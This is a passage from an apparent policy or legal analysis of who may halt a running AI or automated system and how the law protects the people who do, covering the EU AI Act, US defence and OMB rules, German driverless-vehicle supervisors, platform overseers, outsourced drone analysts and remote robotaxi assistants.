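The figures leave out employees who never report. During the House debate in July, Representative Eric Burlison said the housing department's inspector general had found that weak protections discouraged contractors from coming forward (Congressional Record). Better protection could therefore be an improvement even if it led to more complaints and a smaller share of them succeeded.

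### Exaggerated claims and companies' own reports

An operator has more legal options when the supplier has lied about what the system can do. The False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, lets private people sue a company on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. It also protects employees, contractors and agents from retaliation and offers double back pay. A suit doesn't require a danger to anyone's safety, but the company must have known that its claim was false, or recklessly ignored or deliberately avoided the truth.

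Suppliers could plausibly exaggerate what military AI can do, since a buyer may have few ways to test a prediction about a future war. Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (November 2026) covered an investigation by the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, into whether one supplier had misled commands about its ability to predict world events. An analyst who used such a product every day could compare its forecasts with what happened, and might notice a false claim before an auditor did. The False Claims Act would not apply, though, if the predictions were bad but the company had been frank about that.

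Individuals who come forward take a risk, and one alternative to relying on them is to make reporting a duty. US defence policy already requires troops, civilian staff and contractor personnel to report possible violations of the law of war. It doesn't impose the same general duty to report a software error that has not yet led to a possible violation.

Two proposals from 2026 would come closer. A House subcommittee's draft for the 2027 defence bill would create a programme for reporting and analysing AI incidents in the defence department, with provisions for protected disclosures. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls other details vague. Aviation has used such systems for decades. Pilots report their own mistakes in exchange for some protection from penalties, and investigators look for patterns that no single crew could see.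 An AI programme could do the same for operators. If 40 analysts at different bases reported the same strange label, for example, investigators could see a pattern that one report would not reveal.

A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would instead put the duty to report on suppliers. Companies with defence AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that they were material (Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A week is far shorter than any whistleblower procedure, and the reports would come from people who understand the model.

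But the deadline would start only after the company discovered that the problem was material. An analyst might tell a supervisor about the ambulances in March, and the supervisor might wait until June to tell the engineers. The company could argue that the seven days began in June. A duty on companies therefore works best if the people who see the flaw first can also report it directly to the Pentagon, without their employer's permission or fear of losing their jobs.

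## Who may stop a running AI system, and who must

A right to refuse helps most when the work cannot go ahead without the operator. The labelling tool in the ambulance case forwards a label only after an analyst confirms it. If a small software change made the tool forward each label after 30 seconds unless someone rejected it, an analyst who refused to take part would let the label on every ambulance through. To prevent the harm, the analyst would have to reject the label or take the tool offline.

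A court usually judges a refusal by whether the order was lawful. An analyst who is right about the ambulances isn't automatically entitled to take the tool away from everyone else on the shift.

A rule on stopping AI systems can provide a technical means of stopping them, the authority to use it, a duty to use it in some circumstances, and protection from retaliation for using it. The three analysts have only the means, a menu option that nobody has told them they may use. Most AI-specific rules improve the means but leave out protection from retaliation.

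### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to let the people who oversee a system ignore or reverse its output, decide not to use it, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. When interrupted, the system must halt in a safe state. An AI that controls a lift, for example, could trap or injure people if it cut out while the lift was moving.

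For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is a stronger safeguard than a stop button because either person can prevent action by not confirming the match.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support those people. An organisation that has reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the regulator.

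The duty to stop therefore falls on the organisation. An official at a benefits office who halts a faulty system may be doing what the office should have done, but neither article prevents the office from punishing the official. An employer that appoints an overseer and then punishes them for intervening has arguably not given them real authority, which would breach Article 26. The fine can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, but it does not reinstate an overseer who has been dismissed.

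Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect in August 2026 for the systems listed in the act's Annex III, which include many used in hiring, welfare and policing. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed both (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in certain regulated products, such as toys and lifts, it is 2 August 2028. Until the articles apply, European overseers have to rely on national law, their contracts and older EU rules.

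### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons' controls must give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the attack or get an operator's input before continuing.

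The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Only the "operator-supervised" subcategory must let a person end an attack before it causes unacceptable damage. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Supervised weapons can skip this review if they only defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacking objects such as missiles. The military therefore has some incentive to include a stop control, but only for these defensive uses. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

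The directive leaves who may stop the system, and when, to training, tactics and rules of engagement. Operators must use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, which requires an attacker to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is protected. That is the closest thing here to a duty to halt, but it falls mainly on whoever controls the attack. The directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon, whatever their employment status, and contains no provision protecting that person's job.

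The directive might not cover the labelling tool. It applies to weapons that find and prioritise targets but excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, and a program that passes a ranked list to officers could count as either. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring much more targeting software under the directive and its requirement for an off switch.

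On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year (DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026)). In August, a few weeks before the deadline, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the January 2023 version. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth in a letter how the department would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to use their judgement (Gallego (2026)). Outsiders may find the answer hard to check, since DefenseScoop notes that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. Congress may also set its own limits, and by July a Senate panel had approved a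 set of rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026)).

The same memorandum calls for contracts that prevent vendors from "disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval", as Small Wars Journal (2026) summarizes it. This responds to the fear that a vendor could withdraw its model during a war. But if the vendor also supplies the people who run the tool, a loosely worded clause could cover them too. A vendor's analyst who took the tool offline over the ambulances might then put the vendor in breach of contract, while a sergeant who did the same would not.

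### The White House memorandum on high-impact AI

Civilian agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact even if a human makes the final decision, so an agency can't avoid the safeguards just by having someone click "approve".

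The safeguards include testing, operator training, suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. Agencies had a year to put them in place. If a high-impact use does not comply, OMB requires the agency to "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". This duty to stop is firmer than anything in Directive 3000.09, and it applies even if the system has not yet hurt anyone.

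But the duty belongs to the agency. Each agency has a Chief AI Officer who oversees compliance, and agencies are supposed to let trained officials at the lowest appropriate level assess and accept risks. A claims officer who discovers that nobody tested a benefits algorithm can report this to them, but the memorandum doesn't let the claims officer switch the algorithm off. Reporting the problem may mean asking the official who accepted the risk to admit a mistake. If a manager orders the claims officer to keep using the algorithm, the statute on refusing illegal orders would help only if the memorandum counts as a "rule".

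The safeguards have large exceptions. They do not apply to intelligence agencies, and a small, temporary pilot is exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies it. The memorandum also does not cover national security systems, so it would not cover the labelling tool.

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces this memorandum and its Biden-era predecessor to a decade of advocacy that also produced the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. This may explain the gap in protection for staff. The blueprint was mostly about people affected by automated decisions, who need notice, explanations and a human to appeal to, and it offered much less to the staff who hear those appeals.

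All three sets of rules provide for stopping an AI system, but none protects the job of the person who stops it.

### Germany's driverless vehicles

Germany has gone further for driverless vehicles by making an individual responsible for switching them off. A 2021 bill amended the Road Traffic Act to allow these vehicles to move from trials to regular service within approved areas. The amended act requires each vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate its driving function remotely at any time. Kleemann and Arzt (2021) observe in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* that the act places most duties on the vehicle's keeper and seems to be written for commercial keepers, because a private owner could hardly fulfil them. The supervisor will therefore usually work for a transport company.

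Section 1f gives the supervisor four duties.

1. When the vehicle proposes a manoeuvre that it may not carry out alone, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, the supervisor must assess it. They must approve it if the data allows a proper judgement and the manoeuvre is safe.
2. When the vehicle signals that its driving function needs to be off, the supervisor must deactivate it immediately.
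3. The supervisor must assess the vehicle's signals about its own condition and take any necessary safety measures.
4. If the vehicle puts itself into a "minimal-risk condition", the supervisor must contact the passengers at once and make the scene safe.

If a driverless bus loses a sensor in fog during the morning rush and sends the deactivation signal, the supervisor must switch off the driving function. The bus then stops in the safest place it can find and turns on its hazard lights. A manager can't lawfully order the supervisor to wait for the sake of the timetable. The supervisor doesn't have to weigh the delay against the danger or prove afterwards that the bus would have crashed.

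The duty is clear because a signal from the vehicle triggers it, but this is also its main weakness. If the bus doesn't detect a cyclist, it sends no signal. A supervisor who happens to see the cyclist on camera can stop the bus, and ordinary negligence law may well require this, but the explicit duty to deactivate does not apply. The act doesn't require supervisors to watch continuously, and one person may be responsible for several vehicles. The German rule therefore works well for faults the machine can detect, but it would do little about a targeting system that had matched a phone number to the wrong person with high confidence.

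Stopping can also cause harm, so a stop function needs as much testing as the rest of the system. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet because its software had misclassified the collision.

The Road Traffic Act does not protect supervisors from dismissal, but German employment law largely does. An employer with more than ten staff needs a valid reason to dismiss someone who has worked there for more than six months, and the Civil Code bans retaliation against employees who lawfully exercise their rights. Dismissing a supervisor for doing what section 1f requires would very likely be unlawful. A freelance supervisor would have the same duty but not the same protection against losing the work.

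The supervisor can also be personally liable. A 2026 paper by the Bundestag's research service lists the technical supervisor as a new liable party, alongside the keeper and the driver. The keeper must buy insurance that covers the supervisor, so an honest mistake is less likely to ruin the supervisor. This should make supervisors less anxious about stopping too early or too late.

### Europe's protection for people who override platforms

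The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers companies such as food delivery services that organise people's work through an app. Under Article 10, these companies must employ enough staff to oversee the algorithms that allocate work, set pay and monitor performance, and must give those staff the training and authority to override automated decisions. The article also protects them from "dismissal or its equivalent", discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this job.

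Suppose an algorithm cuts a courier's shifts because deliveries were late during a storm. An overseer checks the weather, decides the penalty is unfair and restores the shifts. If the overseer does this 40 times in a week, the company is not allowed to punish them for it, even though the overrides cost it money.

This protection depends on what a person does rather than on their employment status. The words "or its equivalent" seem to cover a freelance overseer whose contract the company ends. Most of the American statutes would leave that person out. EU data protection law already gives similar protection to data protection officers, who check how organisations use personal data.

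Article 10 also applies before anyone knows whether the overseer was right, because it does not require the algorithm to have broken the law or the overseer to have reasonably believed that it did. An employer could still argue that it dismissed an overseer for incompetence rather than for overriding the algorithm's decisions, and the difference would be hard to judge if the overseer had reversed nearly all of them. The directive shifts the burden of proof in favour of platform workers who say they lost their jobs for using their rights, but it does not clearly do the same for overseers.

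An overseer can reverse individual decisions, but the company keeps the power to shut down the whole system. If a review finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the company must take steps to prevent further bad decisions, which may include changing the system or stopping its use. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a government missed the deadline, an overseer generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and may have to wait for the national law. The directive also applies only to platform work, so it could protect an overseer who overrides shift allocations at a delivery company, but not if the same person moved to a hospital and overrode a rota algorithm there.

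### Stop-work rights in dangerous jobs

Workers in hazardous industries have had broader rights for decades. At the US Energy Department's sites, 10 CFR Part 851 lets contractors' employees stop work "without reprisal" when they discover that colleagues face imminent danger or another serious hazard. They must act responsibly and follow the site's approved procedures. Part 851 goes further than Part 708, the department's rule on refusing to take part in work, because it lets one worker halt a job that others are doing.

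If an AI system at a nuclear waste site started moving a crane towards a group of workers, a technician could invoke Part 851 to stop it without knowing why the software had failed. The rule is much less useful if the danger is to people outside the site, because it covers hazards to workers.

Most other private employees in the US have a narrower right. A Labor Department rule protects employees who refuse to expose *themselves* to a danger of death or serious injury. They must act in good faith, a reasonable person must agree about the danger, and there must be too little time for an inspector to deal with it. Where possible, they must first have asked the employer to fix the problem.

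The Supreme Court upheld this rule in 1980 in *Whirlpool v. Marshall*. Maintenance workers at an Ohio factory had to step onto a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor to remove fallen parts. In 1974 one of them fell through and died. Twelve days later a foreman told two others to go onto the screen, and they refused. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and put reprimands in their files. The Court held that the government could protect such refusals, since an employee should not have to choose between their job and their life. But the rule only covered the workers' refusal to go onto the screen themselves. It gave them no power to shut down the factory, and it would not protect an analyst in Florida who stopped a tool that endangers people in another country.

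European law offers more to someone who wants to protect others. A 1989 directive on workplace safety covers workers who face a serious and imminent danger to their own safety "and/or that of other persons" and can't reach their superior. They may take appropriate steps with the technical means available, and must suffer no disadvantage unless they were careless or negligent. This is close to what the contractor's analyst needs at night, when the company supervisor is asleep. But the directive does not apply to armed forces activities that inevitably conflict with it.

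British employment law has a similar rule. A chef, Mr Masiak, refused to cook chicken that he thought unfit to eat, and in 1999 an appeal tribunal held that the "other persons" whom an employee may protect include members of the public. A hospital worker who switched off an AI-controlled drug pump to prevent an overdose could use the same argument if the danger was serious and imminent. An official who halted a benefits algorithm because it was unfair probably could not use it.

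Professional rules protect some American health workers who question orders. In Texas, a nurse who believes in good faith that following an order would breach their duty to a patient can ask a committee of fellow professionals to review it, and the employer may not punish them for asking. The law doesn't mention AI, but if a hospital told a nurse to discharge a patient because an algorithm had recommended it, the nurse's duty to the patient would be the same as if a manager had recommended it.

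| Rule | Technical means | Authority | Duty to stop | Protection for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, articles 14 and 26 | A stop control | The employer must provide it | On the organisation | None for stopping |
| Directive 3000.09 | Procedures for deactivation | Depends on training and rules of engagement | None specific to AI | None |
| M-25-21 | A fail-safe where practicable | With agency officials | On the agency | None |
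| German Road Traffic Act | Remote deactivation | The supervisor | On the supervisor, when the vehicle signals | Through general employment law |
| Platform Work Directive, article 10 | Not specified | Overseers can reverse decisions | On the company, for some harms | Yes |
| 10 CFR Part 851 | Not specified | Workers can stop dangerous work | None on individual workers | Yes |
| US imminent danger rule | None | Only to stay out of danger oneself | None | Yes, on strict conditions |
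| EU workplace safety directive | Whatever is available | When the superior is out of reach | None on individual workers | Yes, unless careless |

### When stopping is the mistake

Lawmakers have a reason to be cautious about letting everyone stop a running AI system. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx, an automatic gun that could detect and shoot at incoming missiles, was on standby. Wrongly halting such a gun during an attack would have much the same effect.

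Leaving a defensive system running can also kill people. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and, less than two weeks later, an American F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. An operator who stopped either launch would have saved lives, but stopping a launch against a real missile could have led to many more deaths.

Stopping an offensive tool is usually less dangerous, because the military can often attack an hour later. Taking the labelling tool offline would prevent about two false military labels a night, but analysts would have to examine 2,000 vehicles by hand, and tired people could easily make more than two mistakes. They would also miss genuine threats if they couldn't finish. A halt is worthwhile if the replacement is safer than the faulty tool, and an analyst may not know whether it is.

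The Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission. This is a sensible design goal, since a weapon could eliminate the risk only by never firing. But it could also make an operator hesitate to stop the system, because a superior can always say afterwards that the risk was acceptable.

The personal consequences of a wrongful halt depend on employment status. A soldier who shuts down an air-defence battery under attack without authority could face a charge of misbehaviour before the enemy, for which the maximum penalty is death. An analyst far from the fighting is much more likely to face a charge of disobedience or dereliction. Civilians mainly risk their jobs, and a contractor may also have to answer for failing to deliver the service.

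A full shutdown is often unnecessary. The ambulance case would be much easier if the analysts could block one label, or every label on vehicles with medical markings, while the rest of the tool kept running. An organisation could let any operator block individual outputs, require a second person to agree to a total shutdown when there is time, and let a senior officer restart the system after recording a reason. Operators would then need less courage to act, and their mistakes would do less damage. An air-defence battery with seconds to respond to a missile has no time to get a second person's agreement, so its commanders have to settle the rules before the attack.

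### How often people override

People who can override AI often don't. In the Polish unemployment scheme described earlier, staff changed the algorithm's category in only 0.58% of cases, according to government figures obtained by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. That rate alone doesn't prove that staff were careless, since the algorithm may have been right in nearly all the other cases. But in a later survey, 44% of employment offices called the profiling useless in their daily work, so staff seem to have left many results unchanged without much faith in them.

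A higher override rate is not necessarily better, because it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the system was wrong. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerised warnings about prescriptions. Many of the warnings were irrelevant, and doctors had learned to click past them, so they could also miss an important one.

Recent experiments deal with this by planting errors in AI advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases and advice from a language model. All the doctors had been trained to use AI and were free to reject its advice. One group got sound advice throughout, while the other got deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. The trial was small, but it suggests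 that training and formal freedom to disagree are not enough to catch errors.

Hiring experiments have found something similar. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI strongly favoured one race, they followed it up to 90% of the time. The participants were online and made imaginary hires, so they had less reason to be careful than a real manager, but also no boss urging them to hurry.

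The amount of work an override takes also affects whether people make one. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions for labelling images, a task quite similar to the analysts'. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged as well as report them, they put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. Paying them for accuracy made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. If rejecting a label takes five clicks and confirming it takes one, the software discourages the analyst from objecting, even if no officer does.

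People do intervene when they have good information and stopping is easy. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault made a child-welfare tool show some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that hotline workers were more likely to depart from the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. The workers could compare the score with other records.

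Programmers who use AI agents behave differently. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users of its coding tool, Claude Code, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Instead of checking every action, they had come to watch the agent and step in when something looked wrong. That may be a better use of their attention, but they could stop the agent with a keystroke and usually lost nothing by doing so.

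None of these studies tested whether people override more when the law protects their jobs. The experiments put nobody's livelihood at risk, and the data from real workplaces don't show whether people failed to override because of fear, trust, habit or lack of time. The best evidence that fear matters still comes from Poland, where managers discouraged overrides, and from Robodebt, where superiors wanted volume from their staff. Researchers could test this better by comparing override rates at delivery companies before and after each country brings the protection in Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive into force.

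## What outsourcing does to human oversight

The staff who checked algorithms in Poland's employment offices worked for the public bodies that used them. When a company employs the overseer, an objection may have to pass through several contractors before it reaches an official who can act on it. US rules are meant to limit this problem by barring contractors from some work.

### What the government may not contract out

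An inherently governmental function is one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. The White House's procurement policy office explained how to recognise one in its 2011 Policy Letter 11-01. The Office of Management and Budget confirmed in February 2012 that the letter also covers defence agencies.

Some functions, such as arresting people, always qualify. Whether other work qualifies depends on how much discretion it involves. A contractor may not choose a course of action for the government unless existing rules limit the choice and officials oversee it, giving final approval where necessary. A contractor may recommend a course of action or carry one out, as long as an official can override it. But the contractor's work must not be so extensive, or so close to a finished decision, that it would "effectively preempt" the official's own judgement.

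The letter lists combat and the command of military forces among the reserved functions. Instruction 1100.22, the defence department's policy on dividing work between troops, civilians and contractors, also reserves discretionary decisions about destructive force for the government, even when the weapon's operator is far from the war zone. A contractor's employee therefore may not fire a drone's missile from Nevada, but may give technical advice to the crew that does. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances* list still includes the instruction, which was last changed in 2017. CNA, a military research centre, found in *Optimizing Total Force Management* that some of the experts it interviewed used the instruction consistently to decide who should do a job, and others did not.

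The contractor's analyst in the ambulance case passes these tests, because officers decide on the strikes and can reject any label. But the analyst can still influence their decisions. If 20 confirmed vehicles reach an officer during a 12-hour shift, the officer has an average of 36 minutes for each. If a faster tool sends 400, which could happen under the same contract, the officer has less than two minutes for each and may do little more than approve what the analyst and the software have selected. Under the policy letter, agencies should consider whether time pressure limits their control. If it does, assigning the work to government personnel may be the only solution.

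An official can also override only what reaches them. An officer can question a label on an ambulance, but if an analyst wrongly rejects the label on a missile launcher, the officer may never hear about the launcher.

The department's staffing policy could make these checks harder. Under the Department of Defense's *Memorandum Directing Implementation of Executive Order 14222* (2026), contractors' staff should fill certain roles, such as analytical research and IT, only if the work is not inherently governmental and no existing employee has the capacity or skills to do it. When contractors are used because employees lack the skills, the officials who check the contractors' work may be unable to do that work themselves. The policy letter requires that there be enough trained officials to evaluate the work independently.

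*Subpart 7.5* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) also bans contracting out inherently governmental functions, but it exempts personal services contracts that a statute authorises, such as those for defence intelligence and special operations units. The rewritten text in the *FAR Overhaul* keeps the exemption, and formal rulemaking on that text is under way, according to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*. The exemption matters for targeting because it removes one check on how closely these contractors can advise the people who release weapons, although Instruction 1100.22 should still prevent the contractors from releasing weapons themselves.

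An analyst can't use the policy letter to refuse an order, because it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. An analyst who believes a government official should be doing the work can only report that concern.

German courts have sometimes limited outsourcing much more strictly than the American test does. The German constitution generally reserves the regular exercise of state authority for public servants. In 2020 Frankfurt's higher regional court ruled that the city could not base parking fines on checks by a private company's staff. Under the American test, recording a badly parked car might count as gathering information for an official. The German court treated the monitoring itself as the state's work, which makes sense if the official who issues the fine never sees the car.

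### What happened with drone video

The US Air Force's drone programme shows how contractors can influence a strike without deciding on it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism obtained a contract under which MacAulay-Brown supplied 187 analysts to the Air Force's special operations command. The contract barred them from commanding or supervising military and civilian personnel. But one analyst said experienced contractors often acted as a "right-hand man" to the people in charge. Contractors tended to be older, while airmen usually moved to another post around the time they became good at the job.

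An analyst at Hurlburt Field said the drone's crew would take anything he wrote in the chat channel "in the most hostile way", and that an observation was hard to take back once he had sent it. He sometimes described what he thought he had seen to the crew's mission coordinator in a private chat before committing himself. The crew was legally free to ignore him, but if he made a mistake, they might already see a farmer as a fighter by the time he corrected it.

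Charles Blanchard, the former Air Force lawyer, called himself a "purist" about contractors flying armed drones, but he was comfortable with a few contractors among the video analysts because many people usually watch the same target. He objected to a contractor telling a commander where the target was, unless the commander could confirm it from the data. Whether the commander can confirm the target is a better test than whether an official signs the order. An AI tool can make that test harder to meet, because a commander can't check a model's reasons for ranking one house above another the way they can check a video.

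Commenting on the Bureau's findings, Just Security wrote that it is tricky to decide which of these functions are inherently governmental. The military was unlikely to avoid the question by doing without contractors. *Wielding a "very long, people-intensive spear"* (Clanahan, 2013) quotes Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, as saying, "We're simply not going to go to war without contractors."

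### Following one request to halt

Suppose the contractor's analyst in the ambulance case works at the end of a longer chain of contractors. The Air Force hires a prime contractor to provide the labelling service. The prime contractor hires an integrator, which connects a commercial vision model to the drone feed, and a staffing company, which employs the analyst. At 2 am, the officer in charge refuses to stop using the tool. The analyst asks the staffing company to get it halted until somebody fixes the ambulance labels.

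| Who | What they can stop | Whom they have to ask | What stopping could cost them | Where the request can die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Their own labels; the whole tool, if anyone has authorised them to use the menu | The staffing company | Their job | The supervisor is asleep, or says to follow the officer's instructions |
| Staffing company | Its employees' work | The prime contractor | Payment, or the subcontract | A manager treats the request as a personnel problem and sends another analyst |
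| Prime contractor | The service it provides | The contracting officer | A termination for default, if it had no right to stop | Managers want proof before they upset the customer |
| Integrator | The connection to the video feed, if it still has access | The prime contractor | A claim for breach of its subcontract | Engineers blame the model and wait for its supplier |
| Model supplier | A model it hosts, but not a copy on military systems that it can't reach | The integrator, and possibly the government | Damages, or future government work | Staff can't see the classified video, so they can't reproduce the error |
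| Air Force | The officer can stop using the labels; the contracting officer can stop the contractor's work | Nobody outside the government | Slower targeting, and possibly compensation for the contractor | Each official thinks the decision belongs to the other |

The officer could have ended the problem in seconds, since the Air Force doesn't have to act on every label it buys. The long route matters when that officer refuses, or when the tool needs a repair that only a company can make. If the staffing company, prime contractor, integrator and supplier each take a day to respond, the tool will process another 8,000 vehicles and, at the error rate assumed earlier, put false military labels on about eight of them.

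Outsourcing can weaken human oversight even when everyone acts in good faith. The staffing company knows the analyst but not the model, and the model's supplier doesn't know what happened on the shift. The government may know less than either. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) question whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to monitor some suppliers' proprietary systems.

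The contract may also lack the usual terms for stopping work. The Pentagon has favoured "other transaction" agreements for new technology, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. These agreements reduce bureaucracy and mostly fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, so its standard clauses on stopping and changing work apply only if the two sides include them. That could be an advantage if they write a clear rule on halts, but if they forget, the analyst's request could lead to a dispute over who has the power to grant it.

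### Remote helpers for driverless cars

Driverless car companies outsource or relocate oversight through remote assistants. When a car's software can't determine what to do, it can contact an assistant, who looks through the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a route. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about these workers. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that some of its assistants were in the Philippines. SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) quotes him as also saying that they "provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles".

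Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Half are in the Philippines and half in Arizona and Michigan, where a separate emergency team handles crashes and talks to the police (Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026)). If each car asked for help once an hour, an assistant would get a new request about every 84 seconds. Outsiders can't check the actual rate, because all seven companies Senator Markey asked refused to say how often their cars need help.

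These assistants have less power to halt a car than Germany's technical supervisors, who can switch off a vehicle's driving function at any time. Waymo's assistants don't monitor particular cars. Waymo explained in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that an assistant answers a request from a car, usually within seconds, and then returns to a pool to help another car. The car decides whether to follow the advice. An assistant who notices that cars keep misreading the same junction can presumably tell a manager, but on this description has no general power to stop the fleet.

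Tesla's assistants are the company's own employees in Texas and California. They can change a car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. But Tesla's software assigns them to cars, and they can't connect to one whenever they like. Company policy gives them a narrow permission to refuse work, since they can stop if they report symptoms of fatigue. Tesla also says it will immediately remove a drowsy assistant from duty and may dismiss them, so assistants are much safer if they report tiredness before a supervisor notices it.

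*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticises Waymo for using workers abroad who have local driving licences but are not required to have American ones. It also reports a one-way delay between car and assistant of 250 milliseconds for Waymo's overseas staff and 150 for its US staff. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about four feet further in the extra tenth of a second. That could matter a lot for remote driving, but a person answering a question takes much longer than that to understand the scene. A licence and good training in American road signs seem more important for Waymo's assistants than the extra delay.

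All the companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But a federal investigation found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. A car that can reject bad advice could also reject a correct warning, so this ability is a poor substitute for letting the assistant stop the car.

Two Waymo assistants who answer requests from the same pool could have very different legal protection. A US statute bars vehicle manufacturers from punishing employees who report safety defects or who refuse to take part in what they reasonably believe is a violation of federal vehicle safety law. An assistant in Michigan could probably use it for a complaint about a defect in the cars, but one in the Philippines probably couldn't, because US courts generally presume that employment statutes don't apply to work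 abroad.

The Philippine Labor Code gives regular employees security of tenure. An employer can dismiss someone for wilfully disobeying an order only if the order was lawful and reasonable. If Waymo uses an outsourcing company there, a remote assistant's claim would normally be against that company, even if the pressure came from a manager in California. The assistant could also win the case in Manila without any American regulator learning about the problem on American roads.

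One US protection that can reach further is the traffic safety regulator's power to pay people who work for vehicle companies for original information that leads to large penalties. In 2021 the regulator awarded more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer in South Korea who had reported engine defects. Hyundai had fired Kim years earlier. An award that large can make up for a lost job, but very few people will get one, and it comes much too late to stop a car.

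Markey wants federal oversight of remote assistance. His office has promised a bill that would set standards for the assistants' location, qualifications and network delay, and reporting requirements for companies. The announcement's summary of the bill does not mention giving assistants authority to halt a car or protecting them from retaliation. Moving every job to the US would bring the assistants under American law, but would not by itself let them stop a car that had not sent a request for help.

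### Who takes the blame

An operator fits Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone" only if they had little real control and also take blame that belongs largely to others.

Elish's term partly fits Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Vasquez had more control than the term suggests. She could have braked, and investigators found that she had been looking at a phone. But they also criticised Uber's weak safety culture, and the car's software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian in time. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez, the only one to face a criminal penalty, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

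Elish's idea fits Waymo's remote assistants less well. In the school bus incident, the public criticized Waymo, and the assistant remained anonymous. The company might still privately discipline an assistant for a wrong answer without checking whether the question or the camera view was poor. That would be unfair to the assistant, but it wouldn't protect the company's reputation, which Elish's idea requires.

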